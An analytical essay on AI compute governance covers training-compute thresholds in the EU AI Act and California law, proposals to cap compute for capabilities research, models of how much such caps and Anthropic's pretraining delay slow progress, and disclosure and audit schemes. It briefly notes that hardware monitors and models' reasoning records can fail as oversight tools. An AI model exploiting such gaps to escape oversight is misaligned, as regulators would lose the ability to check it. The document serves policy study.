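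The cost of so much inference also limits who would use it. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times more inference costs $100. Training with 10^27 FLOP costs about $2.25 billion at the same prices, so the small model is cheaper for anyone with fewer than about 22 million questions. It would therefore suit a group that needs answers to a few hundred dangerous questions better than a company with many customers, which would do better to train the larger model.

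Caparelli Piochi made a similar argument in a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, with DeepSeek's R1 as the main example. R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can come close to the frontier. It is weaker evidence that inference compute made the difference, because o1 also reasons at length. Better training methods more likely explain why R1 needed so little training compute to match o1.

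Better methods make any fixed threshold less effective, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Anthropic announced that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, even including RL, which suggests that California's threshold already misses some strong models.

Caparelli Piochi also argues that safety tests go out of date when customers later use a model with a larger inference budget than the developer tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) supports this concern. A model's score may stop improving because the test limits its time or number of steps, even though more compute could still help.

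The poster proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Testing at a high budget seems the most useful of the three. A limit per call reveals little about agents, because one task can involve hundreds of calls. An agent that makes 300 calls of 30,000 tokens each, for example, writes 9 million tokens. The poster acknowledges that reasoning records are also limited, because what a model writes doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

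### Why the thresholds may still be useful

Ord doesn't think regulators should abandon thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. Ansari likewise considers thresholds a useful first filter that regulators must combine with other rules. Thresholds can help even if they miss some dangerous models, as long as regulators have another way to catch those models.

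Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. The Act's code of practice already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk. According to Ord, regulators couldn't switch to a capability threshold under California's SB 53.

Counting RL compute also helps, but how much depends on the model. It would have made almost no difference for R1, which used little RL compute, but it could double the total for a model like Grok 4. As labs do more RL, they will find it harder to build a strong reasoning model below a threshold that counts RL.

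California's revenue test does not close the gap because it applies in addition to the compute threshold. It exempts small companies but does not bring in large companies whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. Reasoning is now standard in leading models, so this much lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them.

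Thresholds also do little when a lab keeps its best model for its own researchers. Ord says that the European threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that the Act's duties for such use remain undeveloped. Hardware monitoring may not help much either. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warns that monitors can distinguish training from inference only while the two use chips in visibly different ways. Training rollouts already run on the same software as customer requests.

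### Moving compute from research to customers

In their November 2026 proposal, Dean and Larsen distinguish capabilities research, which is work that makes future models more capable, from everything else. They use this distinction instead of the one between training and inference, so rollouts and internal coding agents count as capabilities research when they help build the next model.

The proposal has labs disclose how they use their chips and then shift compute from capabilities research to customers and safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate the shift with these figures, which are invented and don't describe any real lab:

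| Use | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%.

To produce such figures, a lab would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, user and purpose. It would convert the different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs using AI and human judgment, and estimate how much capacity was idle. Its regular report would explain the method, estimate the error and describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. A third-party auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish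 the report where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in financial filings.

They consider this basic procedure too weak against a company determined to mislead, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. Nobody has tested that figure at a lab. If it means 6% of total compute, a lab that reported using 20% of its compute for capabilities research might really be using 26%, almost a third more.

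Much of the error would come from deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that a perfect classification isn't feasible and recommend including doubtful work. Counting everything a lab does would be simplest, but they prefer a narrower rule so that labs can use the remaining compute for safety and outside customers.

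### How much a cap could slow progress

Returns to research compute diminish, so cutting it by 70% slows progress by much less than 70%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a lab divides its chips, assumes that:

pace of progress ∝ √(research share × total compute)

Halving the research share then reduces the pace to 71% of what it was. Cutting the share from 66% to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, reduces the pace to 55%, or to 58% with the exponent of 0.45 that Tadepalli uses.

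Growth in the lab's total compute gradually makes up for the cut. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a lab that cuts its research share from 66% to 20% has as many research chips as before after about 10 months, or after about 13 months if the cap is 15%. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress as AI takes over AI research, by about a year. Their calculation is different, but the simpler one makes a delay of that size plausible. They say they are not very confident in any detail. They consider a year too short and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

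The example also almost triples the compute for other research, including safety. Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research, and compares the two by how much service customers lose. In the baseline version of the model, customers lose less if the compute comes from capabilities research, once that research uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic is past that point. That conclusion may be premature, because the 73% can include safety work, free users and idle chips.

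### Whether serving customers undoes the slowdown

When a lab moves compute to serving customers, it earns revenue that it can use to buy more chips. Gan's model leaves out this effect because it treats the lab's supply of compute as already committed. That is reasonable over one year, since labs order chips a year or two ahead, but the effect could be large over several years.

Suppose a lab would have had 100 chips without a cap, 66 of them for capabilities research. The cap leaves 20% for capabilities research and raises the share serving customers from 21% to 52%. If purchases of chips are proportional to revenue, the result depends on how far prices fall as more capacity goes on sale:

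| Fall in prices | Chips the lab can afford | Research chips under the cap | Research chips if the cap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 50 | 163 |
| 30% | 173 | 35 | 114 |
| 60% | 99 | 20 | 65 |

Even if prices hold, extra revenue doesn't make up for the cap, because research still gets 50 chips instead of 66. The greater danger comes when the cap ends, because if the lab returns to its old split, it would have 163 research chips, about two and a half times as many as if the cap had never existed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses the same concern about slowdowns, and lists AI revenue among the things that increase later spending.

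The first row is probably too pessimistic. If every lab moved chips to serving customers at once, the capacity on sale would more than double, and prices were already falling in autumn 2026. Investors might also pay for fewer chips if labs could use only a fifth of them to develop better models. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will increase spending in steps, after seeing how much products can earn. Strong sales during a slowdown would encourage the next increase.

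A cap on the number of research chips, instead of their share, would break the link between research compute and revenue while the cap lasted. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute. But regulators would have to choose a number and decide whether it should be the same for small and large labs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes a more drastic option, a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their compute for inference.

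Customers also supply training data, such as conversations and records of which answers worked. Dean and Larsen therefore count customer service as capabilities work when the lab later trains on it. In their example, this share falls from about a tenth of all customer service to a fiftieth. Compute is an imperfect measure here because a short exchange can be more useful for training than a long one. Still, the lab needs research chips to learn from the data, and the cap limits those chips, so revenue is the more serious of the two problems.

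SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier research. The cap would start in April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet give a percentage. It covers developers that spend over $1 billion a year on such research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. But they object that it exempts research with models below 10^25 FLOP, which brings back the weakness of a fixed training threshold. They also note that independent checks of compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

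### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had voluntarily delayed one use of compute, pre-training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He adds that no security or safety incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

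In the AI Futures Project's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because most research compute goes to other work, which continues, and the chips reserved for this run can do experiments or RL in the meantime.

A delayed run can also make up some of the lost time by finishing faster. Suppose the run would have taken 100 days, the lab's compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods make that compute three times as effective each year. If the run starts six weeks late, the lab has 17% more compute and can use it about 14% more effectively, so it gets the same result in 75 days. The model arrives 17 days late instead of 42. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did, those 17 days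 delay later progress by about three days.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the forecast, since Anthropic can lose customers if a model arrives several weeks late, even if the research behind later models hardly slows down. The delay also gives the company time to prepare protections for the weights before they exist, which could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

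A waiting period affects research more directly. Amodei proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The total delay can exceed the waiting period because the wait applies to every new model, so each one starts work on its successor later.

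In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence, with a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. Like Lifland, they use the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The AI Futures Project's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* favours combining the two measures, because a compute cap slows research at once, while a waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research.

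Outsiders can't yet check what the six-week delay has changed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pre-training run and would have moved on to post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably speak out if the announcement were false. The records Dean and Larsen propose would be better evidence, because they would show whether the chips went to customers, safety work or other capabilities research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such records, including plans that don't limit compute directly.
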